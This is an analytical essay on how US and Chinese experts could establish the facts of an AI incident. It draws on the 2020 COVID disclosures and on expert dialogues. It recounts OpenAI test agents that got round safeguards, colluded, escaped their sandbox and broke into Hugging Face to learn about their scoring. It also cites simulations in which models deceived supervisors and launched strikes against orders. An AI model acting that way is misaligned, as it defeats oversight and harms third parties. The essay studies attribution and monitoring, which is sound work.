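The two men spoke again on 8 January. The Japan Times (2020), citing two people familiar with Redfield's account, reported that Gao became emotional after acknowledging that the virus was probably contagious among humans. China's official timeline records only that the call concerned "technological exchanges and cooperation".

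Later statements by both men complicate the story. According to Fox News' *Coronavirus crisis sparks new tensions between US and China*, Redfield told a radio interviewer that the Chinese were at first "pretty certain" the virus did not pass between people. National Review reported that Gao told Chinese state television he already suspected human-to-human transmission when he visited Wuhan in mid-January, and was sure of it by 19 January. The accounts are consistent if Gao voiced a fear on 8 January that he could not yet prove. If so, Redfield had good reason to take it seriously, because it contradicted the public position of Gao's government.

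Several Chinese teams had meanwhile sequenced the virus. The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequenced it on 2 January. China CDC did so on 3 January, according to a later paper by its own experts, although the official timeline gives 7 January. On 5 January a Shanghai team under Zhang Yongzhen sequenced it, told the authorities, and deposited the sequence in GenBank, an American government database. But the National Health Commission had reportedly ordered institutions on 3 January not to publish anything about the disease.

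The sequence became public through a personal contact. On the morning of 11 January Edward Holmes, an Australian virologist, posted it on an open website on behalf of Zhang's team. China CDC and two other Chinese teams published their own sequences later that day. On 12 January the Shanghai health authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". They did not explain why, so it is unclear whether the closure was a punishment.

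On 13 January Thailand confirmed the first case outside China, in a traveller from Wuhan. At about that time, Chinese leaders privately concluded that they were probably facing a pandemic, but they did not warn the public for six days, according to an Associated Press story based on internal documents (*China didn't warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020). On 20 January Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his work on SARS, publicly confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. Wuhan shut down its public transport three days later.

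According to a Congressional Research Service briefing (2020), China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on 28 January to accept an expert mission led by WHO. Its foreign members arrived on 15 and 16 February. The mission had 25 members from eight countries and WHO, with one leader from China and one from WHO (WHO, 2020). Two members were American government scientists, Weigong Zhou of US CDC and Clifford Lane of the National Institutes of Health. By the time the mission started work, Wuhan had been under lockdown for more than three weeks and Washington had barred most foreigners who had recently been in mainland China. The mission came too late to inform either decision, though it could still advise governments on what to do next.

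### What was quick and what was slow

The table counts the days from 31 December 2019, when Wuhan first announced the outbreak.

| Step | Date | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of the two agencies speak | 3 January | 3 |
| Wuhan has tests for all suspected patients | by 10 January | 10 |
| Genome becomes public | 11 January | 11 |
| China confirms spread between people | 20 January | 20 |
| WHO staff first visit Wuhan | 20 January | 20 |
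| Washington announces entry restrictions | 31 January | 31 |
| Joint mission with American members begins | 16 February | 47 |

A laboratory can read a genome from one patient's sample, and any other laboratory with a sample can check the result. But to show that a virus spreads between people, investigators need to know who fell ill, when, and whom they had met. Local hospitals and officials held those records. Foreign scientists could design a test from the published genome, but it could not show them how many nurses in Wuhan were sick.

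Admitting that the virus was spreading would also have harmed the authorities much more than naming it. Wuhan's health commission published no updates between 6 and 10 January, while the city held its annual political congress. It then cut its count from 59 cases to 41 and reported no new infections until a provincial congress had ended. On 18 January, more than 40,000 households in one Wuhan neighbourhood held a traditional banquet. The mayor later explained officials had thought transmission between people was limited.

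Foreign experts also waited for physical samples of the virus. A WHO statement of 28 January suggests that China had not yet shared any with the organization, more than two weeks after publishing the genome. Laboratories can design a test from the genome sequence alone, but they need the virus itself to study how it behaves.

Travel policy developed separately. In early January WHO advised against any restrictions on travel or trade with China, partly based on Chinese reports that the virus was not spreading significantly between people. American officials began screening passengers from Wuhan at three airports on 17 January. Two weeks later President Trump suspended entry for most foreigners who had been in mainland China in the previous 14 days, a political decision that virologists could inform but not make.

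Some of the delay was in Washington. Redfield's call alone was enough to get the experts' warning to Azar, a cabinet secretary, on 3 January, but Azar did not brief Trump on the outbreak until 18 January.

Engineers investigating the port outage would probably face the same two tasks, identifying the cause and tracing its spread. They might identify the model behind the agents from a few files, much as a laboratory identifies a virus from a single sample. But to learn whether the same agents were inside other ports, they would need records from many operators, some of whom would rather not admit to a break-in.

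### Do personal ties bring earlier warning?

Many American health officials believed that shared expertise did keep pace with fast outbreaks, and so saw the withdrawal of American staff from China before 2020 as a serious mistake. Reuters (2020) found that the Trump administration had cut the US CDC's staff there from 47 to about 14. One of the lost posts belonged to an American who advised China's training programme for field epidemiologists and left in 2019 after learning that her job would end that September (Taipei Times, 2020). Trump called the story "100 percent wrong" without saying whether the post had been cut, and CDC director Robert Redfield said that his agency was adding staff in China.

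She probably could not have given Washington much earlier notice of the outbreak itself, because China CDC, the agency that American staff in Beijing would have asked, also learned of it late. Wuhan's health commission alerted China CDC on 31 December, the same day US CDC learned of the cases. According to The Wall Street Journal, Gao's agency missed the early signs, and the virus was rampant in Wuhan before he heard of it. He had said in 2019 that China would not have another "SARS incident" because its surveillance network would stop a virus. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* blames the failure partly on a 2012 reform that had cut the disease-control system's staff and income.

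An adviser might have been more useful in January. Medical workers in Wuhan had begun to fall ill in December, which was strong evidence that the disease spread between people, but Chinese authorities did not admit this until 20 January. An adviser who had trained Chinese outbreak investigators for years might have heard about it from them. That could have given Washington up to two weeks' more warning of spread between people, but whether her former students would have risked telling her is a guess.

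Scientists in China would have risked a lot by sharing what they knew. On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours. Two days later they made Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned former classmates about the disease, sign a letter of reprimand. Hubei's health commission reportedly told genomics companies to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy the ones they had. The city's mayor later said that the law on infectious diseases barred him from releasing information without permission from above. It remains unclear who decided to withhold what, but the decision was not up to the scientists.

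Redfield told the US Senate in May 2020 that his agency had "very good interaction" with its Chinese counterpart, but that this was "different than the broader government level," according to the South China Morning Post's *US CDC had ‘very good interaction’ with China after coronavirus outbreak* (2020).

Political control cannot be the whole explanation, because China had the same political system in 2013 and disclosed H7N9 within two days of confirming it. Two differences seem important. In 2013 China CDC confirmed the cases itself, whereas in 2020 the information came first from hospitals and commercial laboratories that answered to local officials. The 2020 finding was also much worse news, and it came just before the Lunar New Year holiday and during two political congresses. Ties between scientists helped a great deal when the authorities were willing to share information. When they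 weren't, those ties still led to Gao's private admission and the release of Zhang's genome, but each disclosure depended on one person's willingness to go beyond the official line.

In both coronavirus outbreaks, infections abroad put more pressure on Beijing than private contacts did. The Thai case seems to have changed the leadership's private assessment within about a day, although Beijing did not inform the public for another week. Like the air samples that revealed the new CFC-11 emissions, the case was independent evidence that Beijing could not withhold. But an outbreak produces such evidence only after it has spread abroad, when it is much harder to contain. In an AI crisis, foreign experts might likewise have no independent evidence until the same agents appeared on systems outside China.

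### Where health ties stand in 2026

The US CDC's office in Beijing is still open. On 7 May 2026 its acting director, Jeanette Rainey, met the head of China CDC before returning home, according to China CDC's *Director Wang Jianwei Meets with Dr. Jeanette Rainey* (2026). Her deputy promised to keep supporting technical exchanges. Since early in the pandemic, the two agencies have held regular online meetings on subjects such as vaccines and measles.

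Scientific contact around these agencies has weakened. American and Chinese health experts at a Track 2 meeting in Hangzhou in June agreed that conditions for cooperation had worsened again over the past year, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Healthcare Consensus Agreement* (2026). Joint academic papers peaked at about 15,000 in 2020 and have declined since. The participants also blamed American visa refusals and the end of US government subgrants to foreign researchers, which had been the main source of money for joint studies. Commercial deals continued to grow. The participants have an interest in more exchange, but the decline in joint papers does not depend on their opinion.

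US-China health cooperation shows some signs of renewal. In September a Beijing hospital and an American medical foundation extended their cooperation for five years, and the US ambassador spoke at the ceremony, according to Xinhua's *Chinese hospital, U.S. foundation carry forward century-old ties, eye global health challenges* (2026). Experts from both countries have also worked on this year's Ebola epidemic in central Africa. China sent two specialists to a new international coordination platform in Uganda in July, according to China Daily's *China CDC experts join intl Ebola fight* (2026). The US CDC's office in the Democratic Republic of Congo is part of the response there.

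The American network abroad may shrink further. Mandavilli (2026), in *New Plan Scales Back C.D.C.'s Work on Diseases Abroad*, reported on a State Department plan, due to start in October, under which countries would choose and pay for US CDC services from a menu. Some officials expected the plan to close about a third of the agency's 60 foreign offices within three years. The State Department denied that its decisions were closing any offices. The plan grew out of an HIV programme and may not affect Beijing, but that programme also trains outbreak investigators and supports laboratories in countries where the next new virus could appear.

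The United States finished withdrawing from WHO on 22 January 2026. The health department's announcement, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (HHS, 2026), cites WHO's handling of COVID-19 and its failure to show independence from the political influence of member states. When WHO publicly praised China's response in January 2020, it had some reason to be polite, because it could not enter Wuhan without Chinese consent. Washington now deals directly with other governments instead of working through WHO, but the direct approach worked worse in 2020. Beijing accepted none of the American offers to send a US CDC team, yet it admitted two American scientists as members of WHO's mission. The United States has now withdrawn all its staff from WHO, so it would be harder for American experts to enter China that way in another outbreak.

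WHO's remaining members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but are still negotiating an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. They now aim to complete it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The United States, now outside WHO, blocked a UN declaration on pandemic preparedness this autumn, partly over pathogen sharing and drug patents, according to the left-wing World Socialist Web Site's *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026).

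Negotiators reported considerable progress in November. However, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that in September negotiators had still not agreed on which laboratories and databases should take part, or on what a government must do when it detects a dangerous pathogen.

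## Which American and Chinese AI experts are in contact, and do they agree?

American and Chinese officials held no formal talks on AI for more than two years after they met in Geneva in May 2024, but experts from the two countries kept meeting. Some build or test AI systems, and others are former officials or security scholars. They agree on many of the dangers but have made less progress on how to establish what an AI system has done or could do, which the two governments would need from them in a crisis.

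### The dialogues and joint reports

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. It has held 14 rounds and produced three reports on terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). More than 40 people attended the 14th round in Munich in February, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026). They discussed what "loss of control" means, how to rank AI risks, and how groups outside government might misuse AI. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) names two private funders of the meetings, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation.

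Computer scientists have a separate forum, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, two of the field's most eminent researchers, took part in its Shanghai meeting in July 2025. Earlier meetings were in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes the "red lines" the scientists proposed in Beijing: nobody should develop systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice they asked governments to prepare for emergencies and to fund research on verifying safety claims, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

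A broader meeting in Singapore in May 2026 led to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and five of the 14 people on its steering committee work at Chinese institutions. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including traceable identity and auditability. An agent built to those principles would leave investigators at the port a record of what it did and for whom.

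Two other groups of experts assess the science for governments. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The UN's own scientific panel has 40 members and presented its first report in July. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicize the evidence.

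These expert networks share people and sources. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Chinese scholars also draw on the report. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, has used its classification of risks, and an essay from one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks cites it on how fast AI is advancing. A government that finds the same warning in all these places should therefore not count each as a separate confirmation.

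### Which governments take part

The US and Chinese governments both took part in the 2024 edition of the International AI Safety Report, but official support for newer efforts is uneven. Two contributors to the Singapore Consensus work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry. British, Japanese and South Korean government institutes also contributed, as did staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the list of contributors includes nobody from a US government body.

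The United States sent a White House science adviser to the UN meeting in July where the scientific panel presented its report. Tanner and colleagues describe this as taking part "at the working level". The US and Chinese governments are also each building their own forum. Twenty-nine countries have signed China's agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 34 joined the United States in a statement favouring growth in AI.

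US and Chinese government testers have closer ties to companies at home than to each other. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) invited organizations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. Even American rivals find mutual testing hard to arrange. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier this year to stress-test each other's public models.

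### Joint papers and national policies

Most contact between American and Chinese AI researchers has nothing to do with diplomacy. They collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's count of foreign co-authors on American researchers' AI safety papers, China overtook Britain as the most common partner in 2017 and has stayed ahead. However, most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

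Unlike participants in a dialogue, co-authors have to agree on a method and a result, so these papers are some of the best evidence that experts from the two countries can weigh findings together. But the team left out its incomplete data for 2023 and 2024, so the count misses the years when AI became a central issue between the two governments. Xiao wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026) that researchers from the two countries had fewer and fewer chances to engage directly.

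A second study, *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compares what governments and companies in the two countries have written about AI. The researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They extracted 430 passages, sorted them by the risk or policy each discussed, and judged how far the two countries' positions overlapped.

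| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Weak robustness; bias; models nobody can interpret; dangerous capabilities; poor cybersecurity | Audits; licensing; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

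The two sides agree most on matters that would rarely cause a confrontation. On dangerous capabilities, they often use similar words for different concerns. An American order focused on how much AI would add to what a weapon-maker could already do. CAICT's tests classify hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned AI-designed chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft omitted them.

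The American side of the comparison is now dated. The executive branch produced 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them in an order by President Biden that has since been rescinded. The judgments of overlap also depend on how the researchers read the passages, since two of them settled disagreements by discussion and the team did not calculate a formal measure of consistency.

### What can rivals safely share?

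Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways joint safety research could backfire. It could make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They conclude that verification and common protocols carry less risk than most subjects.

Verification means checking a claim that a company or government has already made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. The checker does not need to learn anything else about the model. The team compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre could still notice things they were not meant to see, and a rival could hide a way to cheat in the checking software. Developing that software in public,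 with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would reduce the second risk.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident and a list of what to report. They reveal little because they mostly consist of what both sides already know, although governments may shape them to their own advantage.

Shared computing facilities are riskier because a partner could use them to build harmful systems. Joint testing can be riskier too, because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use the same methods to improve its own. Tests of a model's hacking skills may also reveal sensitive knowledge about cyberattacks. The team does not rule out either kind of cooperation, and sees little danger in jointly testing whether models produce false or biased content.

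In the port case, a common reporting form would be an example of a protocol, and checking that the American company had not altered its logs would be verification. But the Chinese government would also want to know whether the model could break into other ports unaided. That would require testing the model's hacking skills, which is among the hardest things for rivals to do together.

### Do they form an epistemic community?

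Haas's definition requires shared values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim. On values, most of these experts want people to stay in control of AI and want to avoid an unintended war. Xiao wrote in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (March 2026) that the two countries share a responsibility not to become "joint contributors to systemic, or even existential, risk". They differ more over who should set the rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She also wants developing countries to have a say, and warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian research.

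Their causal beliefs are closest on misuse. R. David Edelman, an American participant in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that both countries worry about terrorists and other private groups using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Xiao thinks misuse may be the most promising area for early cooperation, but that the two governments may find it politically easier to start with AI's effects on children and jobs.

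Experts on both sides worry about loss of control. In *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that together make an AI system seriously dangerous: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let it act. Engineers at the port could check the records to see whether the agents had departed from their task, whether they had the skill to break in, and who had given them access.

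Scholefield, Martin and Barten note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) that experts disagree about whether and how soon people could lose control of advanced AI. This is partly because they disagree about whether today's large models can lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn and reason across most subjects. In Xiao and colleagues' collection, the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying cites the dispute on this question between Yann LeCun, who doubts it, and Demis Hassabis. Both are prominent Western researchers, so the split does not follow national lines. Someone who shares LeCun's doubts has less reason to fear that today's models will escape control, and might look harder for a human culprit behind the port agents.

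Xiao warns that a government might mistake a malfunction for an attack, particularly when it has little time or information. Sun Chenghao, also at CISS, wants to build on a 2024 agreement between the two countries' presidents that people must keep control of nuclear weapons. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and that the two sides should instead work out which uses are unacceptable. Their shared fear of an accident does not make either country less keen to use AI in war. Qi (2026) observes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that both see AI as key to the future military balance.

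The experts fall furthest short of Haas's definition on tests of validity, because AI researchers in general have few tests that everyone accepts. Scholefield and colleagues report that many regard AI model evaluation as immature, since small changes in a test's wording can change the result. They also cite an argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer biology questions correctly and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

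The Singapore Consensus adds that some models can tell when they are being tested and may hide what they can do. Its contributors agree that this needs urgent research, but agreeing on what to study would not settle an argument over a particular model. Reading server logs is a more established skill than testing such models, so experts could probably agree sooner on what the port agents did than on what the same model might do next.

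Their policy aims vary widely. In October, about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The Singapore contributors describe their work as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. At a Brookings event also in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for something "short of cooperation", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He gave the examples of technical exchanges on how to confine models and how to test models that behave differently when tested.

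The scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety come closest to an epistemic community, since they share a fear of losing control of AI, an account of how it might happen and a list of safeguards. They have not yet agreed on a test for when a system has crossed one of their red lines. The wider set of scholars, engineers and former officials is an expert network. It may be enough to reconstruct an incident, but Beijing and Washington should not expect its members to agree on how dangerous a model is.

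### Should AI researchers lead arms control?

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that diplomats know how to negotiate limits on weapons but cannot yet define or detect the dangers of AI, so AI researchers should take a leading part in the research. They want to build a stronger epistemic community around military AI, and suggest that it include military strategists, diplomats and civilian leaders as well as AI researchers. Both work at an American government laboratory but write in a personal capacity.

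Part of their case rests on simulated crises. In one experiment, five language models played the leaders of rival countries, and all of them escalated, occasionally as far as using nuclear weapons. In a later study of 12 newer models, some deceived people without being told to and launched nuclear strikes against orders. Because these were simulations and developers have since replaced the models, the results show a possible failure but are weak evidence of how often current military systems would fail.

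Verification is the main obstacle to arms control for AI. Inspectors could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, but nobody has a comparable instrument for checking how an AI model will behave in a war. The ban on biological weapons has never had a formal verification system, partly because the same research serves peaceful and military purposes. Critics of arms control also argue that openness can reveal weaknesses to an enemy. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings event that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He would start with standards and guidelines.

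Fujimoto and Benz also suggest that AI models themselves could join such a community. This seems unlikely to help in a dispute between rivals. Beijing would have little reason to trust an American model as a witness, and Washington would have doubts too, given the paper's own examples of models deceiving their supervisors.

There is a stronger case for involving researchers than for letting them lead. The American strategists Adler studied shaped the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after persuading their own government. AI researchers would also need allies in the defence ministries, which make the decisions about military AI.

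### Who could reach a leader the same day?

Some of these experts know senior officials well. While in government, Ryan Hass, who leads Brookings' work on China, helped run an earlier state visit by Xi Jinping. *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025) mentions Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, at a public session of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. Henry Kissinger discussed AI with Xi in person in 2023, a few months before he died. Bengio addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026 (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). But speaking invitations take time to arrange, and former officials have no right to immediate access to a president.

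Edelman values Track 2 talks because governments can use them to explore ideas and deny any responsibility for the results, though he does not think participants can claim more access than officials have. That deniability becomes a drawback in an emergency, when a government needs to know whether the other side stands behind a message.

American AI companies probably have a shorter route to political leaders. Their executives had lunch with the leaders of the G7 countries in June, and the companies would hold much of the evidence about an incident. Government testers at CAISI also have technical contacts with these companies, but they have less authority. A June order on advanced AI put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of early access to new models and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role.

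In China, researchers at CAICT can report to the industry ministry, but nothing public shows how fast a warning would then reach Xi's office. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Chinese participants need a "green light from the top" before they can engage properly. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities have most of the knowledge but governments manage crises. She proposes naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the new incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

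In January 2020 Robert Redfield could call his Chinese counterpart and then a member of the American cabinet on the same day, because he ran a government agency with an obvious equivalent in Beijing. The heads of CAISI and CAICT are perhaps the nearest match in AI, but there is no public sign that they can call each other in the same way.

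## What would experts have to establish in an AI incident, and how fast could they do it?

Even if the heads of the two countries' AI testing bodies could phone each other within minutes of the port outage, they would need findings to report. Experts could establish some of these quickly from the port's own machines. Establishing intent might take weeks, and most of the evidence for it would be in America.

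### The port's first hour, day and week

| When | Question | Evidence | Who holds it | What Beijing could check alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Intrusion or ordinary fault? | Commands sent to the control system | The port | All of it |
| First hour | Are the agents still running? | Live programs and connections | The port and the company | Activity inside the port |
| First day | Which model? | The port's connection records, matched with the company's logs | The port and the company | A guess from addresses and leftover files |
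| First day | Whose account? | Payment and login records | The company and its customer | Nothing, unless the user is in China |
| First week | Accident or instruction? | The user's instructions and the agents' transcripts | The company and its customer | Almost nothing |
| First week | Could it happen elsewhere? | Other ports' records, tests of the model | Many operators, the company | Chinese ports, and the model if anyone can download it |

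In the first hour, the port's engineers would look for evidence on their own machines. A failing component usually produces errors in one place, whereas an intruder logs in, looks around and changes settings. If the port keeps good records, the engineers should be able to tell the two apart fairly soon from the sequence of commands.

It would be harder to find out whether the agents had stopped. The model would be on the American company's servers, while the program that carries out its commands might be on a rented computer in a third country. The engineers could disconnect the port, but the agents could then try the next one. Switching off the affected machines would destroy any evidence held only in memory. The company could cut the agents off from the model, but it would first need to know which customer they belonged to.

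So the most useful message Beijing could send in that hour might be a short list of network addresses and times for the company to check against its records. Such a list would reveal very little about the port.

Matching it against the company's logs would take much of the first day. The search would go faster if the agents had left behind an access key, the string of characters that ties each request to a customer's account. By evening the company could probably name the model and the account. It might still not know who had used the account, because people leave keys where others can find and use them. The customer could help if it was a real shipping firm and not a front.

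Throughout the first week, experts would probably be trying to establish whether the agents had attacked the port by accident or on instruction. The best evidence is the transcript, which records what the user asked for, how the model reasoned and which commands it gave. If the agents had strayed from a booking task, the transcript would begin with the booking request. A user who wanted the port closed would probably have said so somewhere, though a careful one could have disguised the order as a security test. An outsider might also have hidden instructions in a shipping document for the agents to read, in which case the transcript would contain an order to attack that the account holder knew nothing about.

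Beijing could therefore check most of the first hour's findings on its own, but almost nothing that bears on whether to retaliate. The company can often see much more. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) mentions that Anthropic caught an Iran-linked user who was using its Claude models to compile targeting material on the US Navy. CNN reported that OpenAI found a Chinese influence operation through a user who kept a journal of the work in ChatGPT. But other tools produced much of that operation's content, so OpenAI's records covered only part of it.

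### Models that anyone can download

If the agents had used a downloadable model, there might be no company log. A user can copy such a model onto private machines and run it there without contacting its developer again. MacCarthy and Schonander note in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that people can also modify these models without the developer's knowledge or control.

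Investigators would then have no account to trace or suspend. The user might have retrained the model and removed its safeguards, so the copy that attacked the port might not behave like the published one. Even if experts identified the model, that would barely narrow the list of suspects. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that almost all Chinese models are open source, and these models now have users far beyond China. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, puts their traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many models, at about three times that of American models.

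The investigators would have to trace the computers instead. Large models need expensive chips, which many people rent, so a cloud company might have records of payments and of when the machines ran. An attacker with enough money can avoid leaving these records by buying the chips. But a downloadable model is easier to test, because both sides can obtain the published version without asking permission.

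### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. No government was waiting to retaliate, and OpenAI had most of the evidence on its own systems, so the case gives some idea of how fast attribution can be in good conditions.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and put the agents in an isolated environment with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Some exercises were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, found that they could leave one another messages through a shared software store, and escaped to the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how OpenAI would score them.

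OpenAI had earlier warnings. It acknowledges in its technical report that one of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken over the software store. They shut it down, preserved its storage and blocked the routes the agents had used. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

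| Event | Date | Days since the break-in began |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get into Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | 0 |
| Hugging Face discloses a break-in | 16 July | 5 |
| OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own systems | 19 July | 8 |
| OpenAI tells Hugging Face | 20 July | 9 |
| OpenAI tells the public | 21 July | 10 |
| Outside investigators arrive at OpenAI | 29 July | 18 |
| OpenAI and the investigators publish their reports | 26 August | 46 |

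OpenAI took eight days to notice that something was wrong and about one more to connect it with Hugging Face. That is encouraging for the port, since a list of addresses from Beijing might save the company most of those eight days. But somebody would have to ask the right company, because Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July apparently did not lead OpenAI to check its own agents. OpenAI did not know until 19 July that its agents were attacking anyone, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

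OpenAI then invited in two researchers from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

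They also established a motive, which is the hardest part of attribution. The agents seemed to want to understand how the scoring program worked more than to steal the answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, written about a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, still described them as trying to steal answers. That was partly right, since some agents did want the answers. But the main motive became clear only after weeks of work, even though the agents had written down their reasons and OpenAI had the texts. A government with a deadline in the first week would have acted on the earlier account.

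Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI had told them to hack something and had removed safeguards that might have restrained them. Many agents also recognized that the attack was outside their task before they joined it. If they had hacked a Chinese port instead, Washington might have called it an accident and Beijing an attack, even if experts from both countries agreed on everything in the transcripts.

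### How far could a rival trust such an investigation?

OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigators could cover. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026), a short summary of the report with the same title, lists what they had to leave out, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty. The team stated that, except where noted, the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. It took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

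The free access mattered because three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in the time they had. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that the team had mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the incident. The same reader quoted a footnote in which the team describes an AI analyst summarizing a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.

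Some readers thought a report produced on these terms could not count as independent at all. That seems too harsh a judgment of its findings about what the agents did, since OpenAI let the team publish much that embarrassed the company. But Beijing would have good reason to agree with the critics. Someone who suspects OpenAI of hiding an order to attack will assume the order is in a transcript the company did not supply, and three more weeks with the supplied transcripts would not remove that suspicion.

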